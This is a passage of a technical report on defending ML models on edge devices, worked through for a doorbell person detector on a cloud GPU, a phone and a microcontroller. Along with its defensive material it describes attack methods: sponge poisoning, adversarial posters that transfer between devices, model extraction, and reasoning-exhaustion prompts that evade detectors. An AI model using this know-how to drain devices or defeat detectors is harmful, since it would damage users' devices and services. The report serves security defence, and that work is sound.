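An attacker can also make the cloud do the extra work. In the app that sends uncertain pictures to a server, small changes to the pictures raised the share sent from 46.3% to 99.9%. Gu and colleagues report that when the server was already near its limit, this made the slowest 1% of other users' requests take about ten times as long.

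### Models that use more power on every input

In sponge poisoning, the attacker interferes with training so that every input uses more energy, including honest ones. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, introduced this attack. The altered training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w),$$

where $D$ is the training set, $P$ is the part that the attacker controls, $w$ is the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. $E$ estimates how many values inside the network are not zero, by adding up $\phi^2/(\phi^2+s)$ for every value $\phi$. The number $s$ is very small, for example 0.000001. A value of 0 then counts as 0, but a value of 0.01 already counts as 0.99. The attacker can therefore replace many zeros with tiny numbers that hardly affect the answer.

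In a simulated accelerator, an attacker who controlled 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by up to 57% while changing accuracy by no more than three percentage points. Cinà and colleagues report that the attack can almost cancel the accelerator's savings, and that repairing the model may cost too much for most users. Filtering inputs doesn't help because the inputs are ordinary.

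*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested the attack on phones with MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor, a long series of inferences used 16% of the battery with the clean model and 20% to 21% with the two most strongly poisoned versions. On the older Snapdragon 845, which has less advanced AI acceleration, battery use rose from 16% to 18% or 19%, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

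The phone's own power readings also make the result for the newer processor less certain. Average power was about 12% higher with the most strongly poisoned model, but the test finished about 9% sooner. Energy use calculated from the recorded current, voltage and time was only about 2% higher, compared with about 30% from the battery percentages. Huang and colleagues argue that differences between phones limit such attacks, because poisoning may have no effect on an accelerator that doesn't benefit from zeros.

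Sponge poisoning should have almost no effect on the person detector on the reference microcontroller, since the board has no accelerator. An attacker could drain the doorbell's battery much more easily by setting off its motion sensor. Saha and colleagues report that microcontrollers use 0.1 to 0.3 watts. At 0.2 watts, a 20 watt-hour battery could run the chip continuously for about four days. If the doorbell normally woke 100 times a day for ten seconds each time, the same battery would last almost a year, ignoring the camera and the radio. Hanging a moving ribbon in front of the sensor could therefore increase energy use far more than sponge poisoning did in any of these tests.

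### Fixed limits on time, tokens and energy

The defence that needs the least compute is to stop an inference when it exceeds a fixed limit. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends thresholds on energy and delay, so that any input exceeding them causes an error instead of overloading the system. A major advantage of a limit is that it works even when the attack goes undetected. Gu and colleagues cite prompts that trigger very long reasoning and that got past three kinds of detector more than 98% of the time. Asking a model to keep its answer short doesn't count as a limit, because the answer may still be long.

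Suppose a phone chatbot writes ten tokens a second and uses 6 watts. An attack that makes it write 18,759 tokens would run it for 31 minutes and use about a sixth of a typical phone battery. With a limit of 500 tokens, the chatbot would stop after 50 seconds and use less than half a per cent. The limit would also cut off a legitimate request for a long letter, so the app could offer a "continue" button that requires the owner to approve each further 500 tokens.

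A limit that guards against power-draining inputs has to come before the compute-heavy step. Many object detectors propose thousands of overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. Limiting the boxes that enter this step reduces the number of comparisons, but limiting the final list to 300 objects doesn't.

TrackShield, another system in the survey by Gu and colleagues, applies this idea to the object tracker on the Jetson board. It sets its limits so that about 99% of normal video frames stay within them. Under attack, the limits alone reduced tracking time from 140 to 12.6 milliseconds, and also removing suspected false objects reduced it to 6.3 milliseconds. The whole defence added about one millisecond per frame. However, the most aggressive setting cut a standard tracking score on normal video from 57 to 15. The attacker in these tests had not adapted to the defence.

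Limits on a shared server can also hurt honest users. When an attacker used many fake identities against the app that sends uncertain pictures to the cloud, a limit on all requests from unidentified users reduced the longest delays for other users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But with the limit, the server also rejected 52.1% of legitimate unidentified requests, up from 2.8%. The device then had to answer those itself, with its less accurate model.

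The company could protect the microcontroller doorbell's battery by limiting how often it runs the detector. A time limit on each inference would achieve little, because every picture takes the same time. After ten minutes of continuous movement, for example, the doorbell might classify one picture every ten seconds, though on a busy street it might then notice a visitor up to ten seconds late. It should slow down rather than stop, because if it stopped after reaching a daily limit, a burglar could use up that limit with a moving ribbon and then walk to the door undetected.

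## Limiting the damage from one captured device

Someone who extracts the person detector from one doorbell, either through its software or by measuring the chip, has white-box access to every doorbell that runs the same release. An adversarial poster that fools their own doorbell should also fool a stranger's on the first try. Oesch and colleagues therefore advise defenders to assume that some extractions will succeed and to limit what the attacker gains from them.

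### Attacks that carry over to other devices

In October 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested defences against this kind of attack in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. In a first experiment on a simple network, adversarial training and random changes inside the network gave some protection against an attacker who had no copy of the model, but failed against one who did. Only retraining the model with different settings for each device still helped in that case.

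In a later comparison, adversarial training stopped 0% of the attacks that came from another device. A network with random layers stopped at most 5.19%, and only 0.78% when the attacker could try ten times. A picture that fools one copy of a model will fool every identical copy, however the company trained it, but adversarial training can still be useful because it can make such a picture harder to find.

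VeilNN turns one trained model into a different version for each device. It adds neurons whose contributions cancel out, changes the weights slightly, and splits, merges or inserts layers. The weight changes matter most here, because rearranging a network without changing its answers leaves its weaknesses in place.

On average, 49.19% of the attacks prepared on one device failed on the others, and the average for each of the five kinds of attack was between 44% and 58%. Performance on ordinary pictures differed from the original model's by about 3.3% on average. When Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to the pictures, the share of attacks that VeilNN stopped fell from 57% to 35%, and the share that retraining stopped fell from 44% to 30%.

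All the tests used image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. To fool a classifier, a printed poster usually needs larger changes than a digital picture, and VeilNN was weakest against large changes.

*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a method that needs less computation. It treats each neuron's weights as an arrow and changes its direction but not its length. For example, it might change the weights (3, 4) to (3.25, 3.80), which also have a length of 5. Each device needs one short calculation and no retraining.

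The method stopped 68.68% of attacks on average, but this figure is not comparable with VeilNN's. *Mind Your Boundaries* counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted, while the VeilNN study counted any wrong answer. The doorbell company's detector has only two answers, so any wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted. The company would also have to repeat the test at 8 bits, because the researchers stopped at 16 and coarser rounding could remove some of the variation.

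### The cost of variation, and attackers with several devices

Retraining a model for every device takes a lot of computing time. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), each new copy of an image classifier took about 3,800 seconds on a data-centre GPU and 78 MB of storage. At that rate, 100,000 copies would take 12 years on one GPU. The person detector would train faster, but the company would also have to test each version. If each test takes just under two hours on a small board, testing 100,000 versions would take about 21 years of board time.

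Distribution is also harder. App stores normally give every user the same package, so a phone app would have to download its own version of the model after installation. Each update would need a matching file for every version.

A company could settle for 20 versions. Suppose an attack on one version works on half of the doorbells that run other versions. One theft exposes the 5% of doorbells with the same version and half of the remaining 95%, or 52.5% in total. Giving every doorbell its own version would only reduce this to about 50%. If the attack instead worked on a tenth of the doorbells that run other versions, 20 versions would bring the total down to 14.5%. The company should therefore make attacks less likely to carry over between versions before it makes more of them.

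An attacker who buys ten doorbells at random would get about eight of the 20 versions, which run on 40% of the fleet. The attacker can also work out the original model by comparing the copies. If four doorbells store the same weight as 0.43, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.39, the average is 0.40, which may be close to the original value. VeilNN rearranges layers partly to make such comparisons harder, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how the attackers' success rate changes with the number of captured devices. They found that attackers succeeded 80% of the time with the original model and 46% of the time with one altered copy.

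The 2021 study measured attacks with several copies of a model, each with a small added component that creates steep bumps and dips in the model's scores. An attacker's search tends to follow these bumps and dips, which are in different places in each copy. The component takes 2 KB of storage and adds 0.4 milliseconds to an inference that normally takes 3.5 milliseconds. Between 0.5% and 9.2% of successful attacks also worked on another copy, compared with 5.4% to 27% for retrained models.

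These rates are much lower than VeilNN's, probably because the 2021 attacks used the smallest change that would fool one copy, and such a change is often slightly too small to fool another. The study also assumed that attackers could not read the weights. An attacker who can read them might remove the extra component, so the method is not much use on a doorbell without protected hardware.

The attack's success rate rose steadily as the researchers combined more copies. In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) varied the strength of the added component from picture to picture, and the success rate then levelled off near 15% with forty copies on CIFAR-10. They could run a second type of attack with at most ten copies, and could not tell whether its success rate was levelling off or still rising.

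### Signing a release and preventing rollback

Giving each doorbell a different model does not help if they all accept the same malicious update, so the company also has to protect each release. It first writes a manifest that lists the approved model, the code that prepares its inputs, the runtime and the hardware settings. It then signs the manifest with a private key that never leaves the company's protected hardware. Each doorbell holds the matching public key and can check the signature without an internet connection.

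Secure boot repeats the signature check every time the device starts, beginning with code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. Some very small devices lack secure boot, so an attacker with a programming cable can replace the program that checks signatures. A signature also shows only who released a file. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends separately checking where each component came from and how its maker built it, because an approved device can still load a poisoned model.

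Old releases are a problem because their signatures remain valid. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that version 8 fixes. An attacker could put version 7 back on an updated doorbell and use the flaw. To prevent this, the doorbell stores a minimum version number that can only increase. However, an offline doorbell that still runs version 6 will accept version 7 because it has received no information about version 8.

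Some small chips store this number in fuses that they can burn only once. With 32 fuses, a company that raised the minimum every month would run out in less than three years, so it should raise the number only for security fixes. If version 8 turns out to be worse than version 7, the company has to release the old model again as version 9. The doorbell also needs room for both the old and new software to survive a power cut during an update.

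On a rented GPU, the company can test a new model on a few requests, switch all customers to it within minutes and switch back if it fails. The company needs no spare storage in customers' homes and does not have to wait for them to install anything.

### Separate keys and attestation

If all doorbells share one decryption key, someone who extracts it can open every later release. If each doorbell has its own key, the company can exclude a captured device from the next release. The company can encrypt the model once and then encrypt only the model's key for each doorbell. For 100,000 doorbells, the encrypted keys take up 4 MB at 40 bytes each, while encrypting the 325 KB model separately for each doorbell would produce 32.5 GB of files.

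Even if each doorbell has its own key, they all hold the same weights, and the attacker can buy another doorbell to decrypt the next release. The factory also has to install and record every key safely. On a microcontroller without protected key storage, an attacker may be able to read the key along with the model.

The company's server can require attestation before releasing a model key. Microsoft suggests treating the release as a lease that the device has to renew with fresh evidence. For example, a doorbell might renew its lease every week and lose access if its software no longer matched an approved version.

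An offline doorbell can't renew the lease. If it stops working when the lease expires, a long internet outage will disable it, but if it keeps working, a thief can continue to use it by keeping it offline. A small device may also lack a trustworthy clock, in which case an attacker could set the date back to keep the lease valid. Microsoft says disconnected devices must check and enforce the rules locally, and that risky operations should wait unless the hardware can protect them and provide acceptable evidence.

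The confidential computing company OPAQUE has published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. A model's developer specifies which hardware and software may decrypt the model, and a key server checks attestation from the processor and, if required, the GPU before releasing the model key.

The public demonstration runs in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). Its test suite has 91 checks, but none verifies a GPU's cryptographic evidence. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public tests are therefore evidence that the protocol's logic works, but not that any chip is secure. An attacker who extracts a device's attestation key, as happened in the *TEE.fail* experiments, can also impersonate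 that device to a key server.

### Finding and removing a compromised device

The company can check for altered models by sending doorbells test pictures with known answers. If an altered model misses 5% of visitors, 20 pictures of people have a 64% chance of exposing it, and 100 pictures have a 99.4% chance. The ESP-EYE takes about a minute to process 100 pictures.

Test pictures can easily miss a backdoor that is triggered by a yellow sticker. An attacker who controls the doorbell can also recognise the test pictures and answer them with the original model. An offline doorbell can test itself, but an intruder could change the expected answers stored on it too. Oesch and colleagues consider test inputs most useful against a backdoor in an official release, because the other checks will accept that release as genuine.

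When the company finds a compromised doorbell, it can revoke the doorbell's credentials. An offline device won't receive the message, and other devices that communicate with it directly may continue to trust it until they receive an updated list. False alarms are also a problem. If a daily check wrongly flags 0.1% of 100,000 doorbells, the company must deal with 100 healthy devices each day. For a doorbell this is mainly a nuisance, but Oesch and colleagues warn that shutting down a healthy drone or heart monitor could do as much harm as an attack.

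After a theft, the company may want to replace the model on the whole fleet. If 90% of its doorbells install the new release within a month, 10,000 will still be running the stolen model. Even the updated doorbells may remain vulnerable, because a slightly corrected model will probably share most of the old one's weaknesses. The replacement has to differ enough that pictures designed to fool the old model no longer work, which the company can test by making such pictures itself.

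### Replacing the signature algorithm

All these checks depend on signatures that nobody can forge. A doorbell may stay in use for ten years, and its first start-up check may use an algorithm and a public key that are fixed at manufacture. In the mailing-list discussion *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Ounsworth (2025) proposed the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for the risk that somebody breaks such an algorithm during the device's lifetime.

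On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the doorbell company cannot tell from the statement whether its signatures are affected. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

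Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called for a faster move to post-quantum algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the agency also wanted operators of national security systems to be able to change algorithms easily. NIST calls this crypto agility and includes hardware and firmware in its definition. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported that the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

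The usual signature algorithm on small devices is ECDSA. NIST's main post-quantum replacement, ML-DSA, has three security levels and much larger keys and signatures:

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | 50-byte radio packets per signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with the P-256 curve | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 2 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 49 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 67 |
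| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 93 |

An ML-DSA-44 signature is about 38 times as large as an ECDSA signature, but it would add only 0.7% to a 325 KB model update. The key and signature together would take up about 0.2% of the reference microcontroller's storage. The size matters more for a sensor that sends signed attestation reports over a slow, low-power radio. Checking the signature also requires working memory, which is scarce on the smallest chips.

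The company can send the doorbell an update, signed with ECDSA, that installs an ML-DSA key and the software to use it. The update has to arrive before anyone can forge ECDSA signatures, because afterwards the doorbell can't distinguish the company's update from an attacker's. A doorbell that stays in a warehouse until then will miss it. The code that starts the device is harder to change. If the chip's fixed code accepts only ECDSA, updating the later software does not fully solve the problem.

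In conference slides, Stern (2026) asks manufacturers to make sure that all new hardware can at least be upgraded to full quantum resistance. This probably requires a quantum-resistant signature at the root of trust. A new doorbell could require both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature from the start, so that an attacker would have to break both algorithms. Together, the two signatures would take up 2,484 bytes. On a cloud server, the company can usually change the algorithm by updating software and certificates, although the server's start-up code may have the same limitation as the doorbell's.

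### Watermarks and per-device fingerprints

If a competitor sells a suspiciously similar detector, a watermark can help the company prove that it is a copy. Some watermarks are patterns in the weights. Others make the model give unusual answers to secret pictures. Suppose the company uses 30 such pictures. A model that guesses at random, with an even chance of matching each answer, would match all 30 about once in a billion tries. Real models don't guess at random, so the company also has to check how often unrelated detectors match. A watermark with secret pictures works much like a harmless backdoor, so a backdoor scanner may flag it.

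A company can often watermark a finished model without retraining it. The watermarking tool THEMIS did this for 327 of the 403 Google Play apps on which it was tried. That success rate does not measure how often a watermark would survive if a thief retrained the model, deleted some of its weights or trained an imitation on its outputs.

A per-device fingerprint is a watermark that differs from one doorbell to the next, so that the company can trace a leak. Seventeen bits allow 131,072 combinations, enough to identify 100,000 doorbells, but the mark needs many more bits to survive damage and keep the company from accusing an innocent customer. An attacker with two copies can compare them, find the weights that differ and mix the two marks. Some codes resist this, but their length grows roughly with the square of the number of copies an attacker might combine.

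The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that differences between copies could also help trace an attack. An adversarial picture tends to exploit quirks of the copy the attacker used, so the company might be able to link a doctored poster to a particular doorbell. That may not identify the attacker, who could have bought the doorbell with cash or stolen it. Watermarks and fingerprints also can't stop someone from using a stolen model in private, where the company can't examine it.

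### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most connected products sold in the EU, including doorbells and phone apps. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report for those is due within a month of the fuller notification.

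Stealing a model does not necessarily trigger these duties. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited when a malicious actor uses it in a system without the system owner's permission. Someone who extracts the weights from a doorbell they bought owns that system, so the company might not have to report the theft. If the same person used a flaw to break into other people's doorbells, the company would have to report it. It is less clear whether the company would have to report an attack that uses an adversarial poster, because the Act does not specify whether a model's ordinary mistakes count as vulnerabilities.

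Most of the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless they expect the product to be in use for less time. Security updates must normally be free and, where suitable, install automatically by default, with a way to opt out. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.

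These rules require the doorbell company to provide updates, but they can't ensure that an offline doorbell installs them. They also give the company a practical reason to make its signature algorithm replaceable, since a doorbell sold in December 2027 may need signed updates until at least December 2032.

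## Defence budgets worked out for a cloud GPU, a phone and a microcontroller

The doorbell company has to choose defences for three products. Each defence uses memory, time or electricity, or lowers accuracy, and one that fits by itself may not fit alongside the others.

### What the detector uses without any defences

*EdgeMark* (2025), a benchmarking tool for small devices, lists the detector at 221,794 weights. The detector's 325 KB file is larger than the weights alone require because it also describes the layers and holds constants for scaling. Processing each picture takes 7.6 million multiply-accumulates, each a multiplication followed by an addition. Saha and colleagues report 15.7 million operations for the same network, probably because they count multiplications and additions separately.

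The microcontroller calculation uses the STM32U575, which is newer than the benchmark's reference board and has TrustZone-M. The manufacturer, STMicroelectronics, reports that the detector takes 176 milliseconds per picture with Google's runtime. The detector and runtime together fill 393 KB of storage and 101 KB of working memory. STMicroelectronics suggests estimating energy as time × current × voltage, which gives 0.176 s × 0.014 A × 1.8 V = 4.4 millijoules.

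STMicroelectronics also lists a time of 74 milliseconds with its own runtime, but that program and its weights take up only 98 KB. That is too little for 221,794 one-byte weights, so the test probably used a smaller network.

The choice of chip and software can matter more than most defences. Plumerai (2022), which sells a competing runtime, quotes official results of 209 to 337 milliseconds for the reference board's chip, depending on the software. In the *Edge Impulse* tests, a Raspberry Pi Pico took 2.2 seconds.

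For the phone, Google's *Benchmark Interpreter API* lists 5.0 milliseconds on a Pixel 4 for the full-size version of the network, which does about 75 times as many operations. The budget uses 5 milliseconds as an upper limit. Dividing by 75 would give 0.07 milliseconds, which is too low because starting even a small calculation takes some time. At the 8 watts that Saha and colleagues list for a phone processor, each picture uses at most 40 millijoules.

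Nobody seems to have published a time for this detector on an L4 GPU. The closest measurements are in *CARB* (Nguyen and Pan, 2026), which tested thousands of image networks on two desktop GPUs. On an RTX 5090, the median time for the simpler networks was 4.8 milliseconds for one picture and 24.3 for a batch of 256. The older RTX 3080 took about twice as long. If the L4 takes twice as long as the RTX 5090, it would need roughly 10 milliseconds for one picture and 50 for a full batch. At its rated 72 watts, the full batch would use about 14 millijoules per picture.

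Their figure of 27.8 joules for a single picture must cover all 100 runs of the test loop, because using that much energy in 4.8 milliseconds would require 5,800 watts. One run therefore used about 0.28 joules.

| Platform | Time per picture | Energy per picture | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 cloud GPU | 10 ms alone, 0.2 ms in a batch of 256 | 720 mJ alone, 14 mJ in a batch | Time scaled from other networks and GPUs, energy from rated power |
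| Pixel 4 phone | At most 5 ms | At most 40 mJ | Time measured on a larger network, energy from typical power |
| STM32U575 microcontroller | 176 ms | 4.4 mJ | Time measured, energy calculated from average current |

*More is Different* (2022) compared a server built from phone chips with NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The GPUs processed single inputs faster but used more energy, and with batches of 64 they were sometimes as slow as the phone chips or slower.

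### Setting the limits

Suppose each doorbell takes one picture a second while something is moving, and 1,000 pictures a day in total. The limits below are assumptions, and a different product would need different ones.

- **Cloud GPU.** If 5% of 100,000 doorbells are active at the busiest moment, the service receives 5,000 pictures a second. The company will pay for five L4s, which have 24 GB of memory each and together use at most 8.6 kilowatt-hours a day. The server has half a second to answer.
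- **Phone.** The app may use 500 MB of memory, one second per picture and 1% of the battery a day, or about 680 joules.
- **Microcontroller.** The chip keeps a spare copy of all its software in case an update fails, so each copy can use half of the 2 MB of storage. If the camera, network and update software take 500 KB, the detector and its defences can have 524 KB. They can also have 486 KB of the 786 KB of working memory, and one second per picture. The 20 watt-hour battery has to last a year. A tenth of it is for the detector, which comes to 20 joules a day.

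Together, the defences can also lower the detector's accuracy by no more than about six percentage points, which is its margin above the benchmark's minimum.

### Adding one defence at a time

There seem to be no published timings for signature checks, decryption or TrustZone-M isolation on this microcontroller. The running total assumes that the doorbell wakes 100 times a day and each time spends 0.2 seconds checking the signature and 0.1 seconds decrypting the model. It allows 45 KB of storage for the extra security software and a 2% slowdown for isolation.

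| Defence added | Cloud: GPUs needed | Phone: time per picture, energy per day | Microcontroller: storage, working memory, energy per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5 ms, 40 J | 393 KB, 101 KB, 4.4 J |
| Signature check | 1.0 | 5 ms, 40 J | 408 KB, 101 KB, 4.9 J |
| Encrypted storage | 1.0 | 5 ms, 40 J | 418 KB, 426 KB, 5.2 J |
| Robust weights from training | 1.0 | 5 ms, 40 J | 418 KB, 426 KB, 5.2 J |
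| Three versions of every layer | 1.0 | 5 ms, 40 J | 862 KB, over the storage limit |
| Instead, three versions of the first two layers | Not needed | Not needed | 431 KB, 439 KB, 5.2 J |
| Isolation in a TEE | 1.2, of another type | 5.1 ms, 41 J | 451 KB, 449 KB, 5.3 J |
| 100-copy smoothing | 122 | 0.51 s, 4,100 J | 18 s per picture, 453 J |

Encrypted storage uses most of the microcontroller's working memory, because that memory has to hold the decrypted weights. The reference board has 640 KB instead of 786 KB, so it would have to decrypt the layers one at a time for every picture.

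Robust weights don't change the running totals, but they may use up the accuracy margin, since the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison lost more than six points of accuracy on average. A larger model can recover some of that accuracy on a GPU or a phone, but the microcontroller's model has to be trained against smaller input changes instead.

The microcontroller doesn't have enough storage for three versions of every layer, or even two. The company can apply this defence only to the layers that are easiest to attack. Kurian and colleagues did this with EfficientNet, and its file grew by only 4%. The table's figures for the detector are based on the assumption that its file would grow by a similar percentage.

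Isolation adds little overhead on all three platforms, but to use it the company would need a GPU other than the L4 in the cloud and the manufacturer's permission on the phone. The cloud figure in the table includes 25% spare capacity.

Smoothing exceeds the energy limits of the phone and the microcontroller, and it needs more than the five GPUs allowed in the cloud. All 100 copies of a picture fit in one batch on a cloud GPU, so the answer still arrives in time, but the company would need 122 GPUs to smooth every picture. With five, it could smooth about 3% of them, such as those that are difficult for the detector.

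The phone would finish in half a second but might use 6% of its battery a day. If the detector took 0.07 milliseconds, 100 copies would use less than 0.1%, so the company would have to measure the detector's running time before deciding.

The microcontroller has enough energy for four copies and enough time for five. Even if all four copies agree, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on the true probability of that answer is only $0.001^{1/4} = 0.18$. A guarantee requires a bound above 0.5, which takes at least ten copies.

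An accelerator would change this result. Syntiant reports that its Core 2 chip ran the benchmark's person detection in 4.1 milliseconds using 97.2 microjoules. At that rate, 100 copies would take 0.41 seconds and use 9.7 joules a day, within both limits. These figures exclude the work of adding the noise, and the accelerator might not support the other defences.

### Why the totals are only estimates

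Overheads don't always add or multiply neatly. On Google's Edge TPU, Kurian and colleagues found that a small network took 3.56 times as long as the original with three versions of each layer, 5.57 times as long with six, but only 4.91 times as long with seven. The table is based on the microcontroller running only the version it picks, so the time stays the same. If it slowed down as much as the Edge TPU, each picture would take 0.63 seconds, and storage would still be the first limit it exceeded.

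Time is also a poor guide to energy. In Nguyen and Pan's tests, going from one picture to 256 increased the median time 5.1-fold and the energy 15.9-fold. Large batches that kept the GPU busy used 35.4 times as much energy as small batches that did not, but took only 11.2 times as long.

Defences can also need the same resource. Even if the microcontroller had enough storage for three encrypted versions of every layer, it couldn't hold them all decrypted in working memory. It would have to decrypt the chosen versions for each picture, which might add 0.07 seconds. The company therefore has to test the defences together on the actual device.

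### Choosing defences for a particular attacker

A stranger with a doctored poster can only control the detector's input. Against this attack, the company should use its allowed loss of accuracy for adversarial training. On a server or a phone, it can also apply smoothing to pictures the detector is uncertain about. Encryption, isolation and extra versions of the layers do not stop the detector from misreading a poster.

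An intruder with software control can ignore the detector and report a false answer, so robust weights don't help. The microcontroller doorbell needs signature checks and TrustZone-M, which keeps the weights and the detector's decision away from the network software. A rented server needs confidential computing. On a phone without access to the secure world, the company can fall back on obfuscating the model with a tool like Zhou and colleagues'. The extra memory this takes is trivial for a model this small.

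Someone who gets hold of a doorbell can attack its storage and measure the chip. Huckelberry and colleagues say safeguards built into microcontrollers can protect against attacks through exposed connections, so the company should switch on these safeguards first. It should also encrypt the model and keep several versions of the most vulnerable layers.

The company also has to protect the rest of the fleet. Adversarial training does little against attacks prepared on another device's identical model, so the company may want to use part of the accuracy margin for VeilNN, which varies the model from device to device. If the detector lost 3.3 points, the average change that Zhang and colleagues measured, fewer than three would remain for adversarial training. Adding random changes to the weights would be a poor substitute for VeilNN, because it lowered accuracy by up to 22.5% at strengths where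 VeilNN lowered it by less than 5%.

The microcontroller also has enough energy left to process every picture twice and compare the answers, which would catch some glitches. That would take 0.36 seconds per picture and bring the total to about 10 joules a day. Huckelberry and colleagues say that limited resources restrict comprehensive defences against faults on such devices, but this doorbell processes few enough pictures to have the energy for one.

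### A language model with three billion weights

At 4 bits per weight, a three-billion-weight language model takes up 1.5 GB, about 750 times the microcontroller's storage. *Deeploy* (2024) notes that most work on running models with more than a billion weights on devices targets chips that have several gigabytes of external memory and draw several watts.

Suppose a phone can spare 3 GB of memory and 5% of its battery a day for a chatbot that writes ten tokens a second at 6 watts. A 200-token answer takes 20 seconds and uses 120 joules, so the phone can give 28 such answers a day. The defences add up differently than they did for the detector:

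- Fingerprinting the file for a signature check would take about 12 seconds at the speed measured on a desktop processor in the *BridgeHammer* tests. That is acceptable at installation but annoying every time the app starts.
- Three versions of every layer need 4.5 GB, so memory runs out first.
- A design like *TZ-LLM*, which slowed token generation by at most 4.9%, would lengthen the answer to about 21 seconds. It would need the phone maker's cooperation.
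- Generating 100 answers one after another would take 33 minutes and 18% of the battery. The answers would also rarely match word for word, so the phone could not simply take a majority vote.

An L4 GPU has enough memory for three versions of the model. It could also generate many answers at the same time, but this would use capacity that could serve other customers.

The table below applies the same limits. "In part" means that the platform can run only a weaker or more selective form of the defence, or needs somebody else's cooperation to use it.

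| Defence | Detector on a cloud GPU | Detector on a phone | Detector on a microcontroller | Chatbot on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Affordable | Affordable | Affordable | Affordable at installation |
| Encrypted storage | Affordable | Affordable | Affordable with enough working memory | Affordable if decryption overlaps with loading |
| Robust weights from training | Affordable with a larger model | Affordable with a larger model | In part: six points of accuracy to spare | Affordable, since the work happens on the cluster |
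| Different weights for each device | Not needed | In part: a limited number of versions | In part: competes with robust training for accuracy | In part: each version is a 1.5 GB file |
| Three versions of every layer | Affordable but rarely useful | Affordable | In part: only a few layers | Not affordable: memory |
| Isolation in a TEE | Affordable on a GPU with a confidential mode | In part: needs the phone maker | Affordable with TrustZone-M | In part: needs the phone maker |
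| 100-copy smoothing | In part: about 3% of pictures | In part: depends on measured energy | Not affordable without an accelerator: energy, then time | Not affordable: time and energy |
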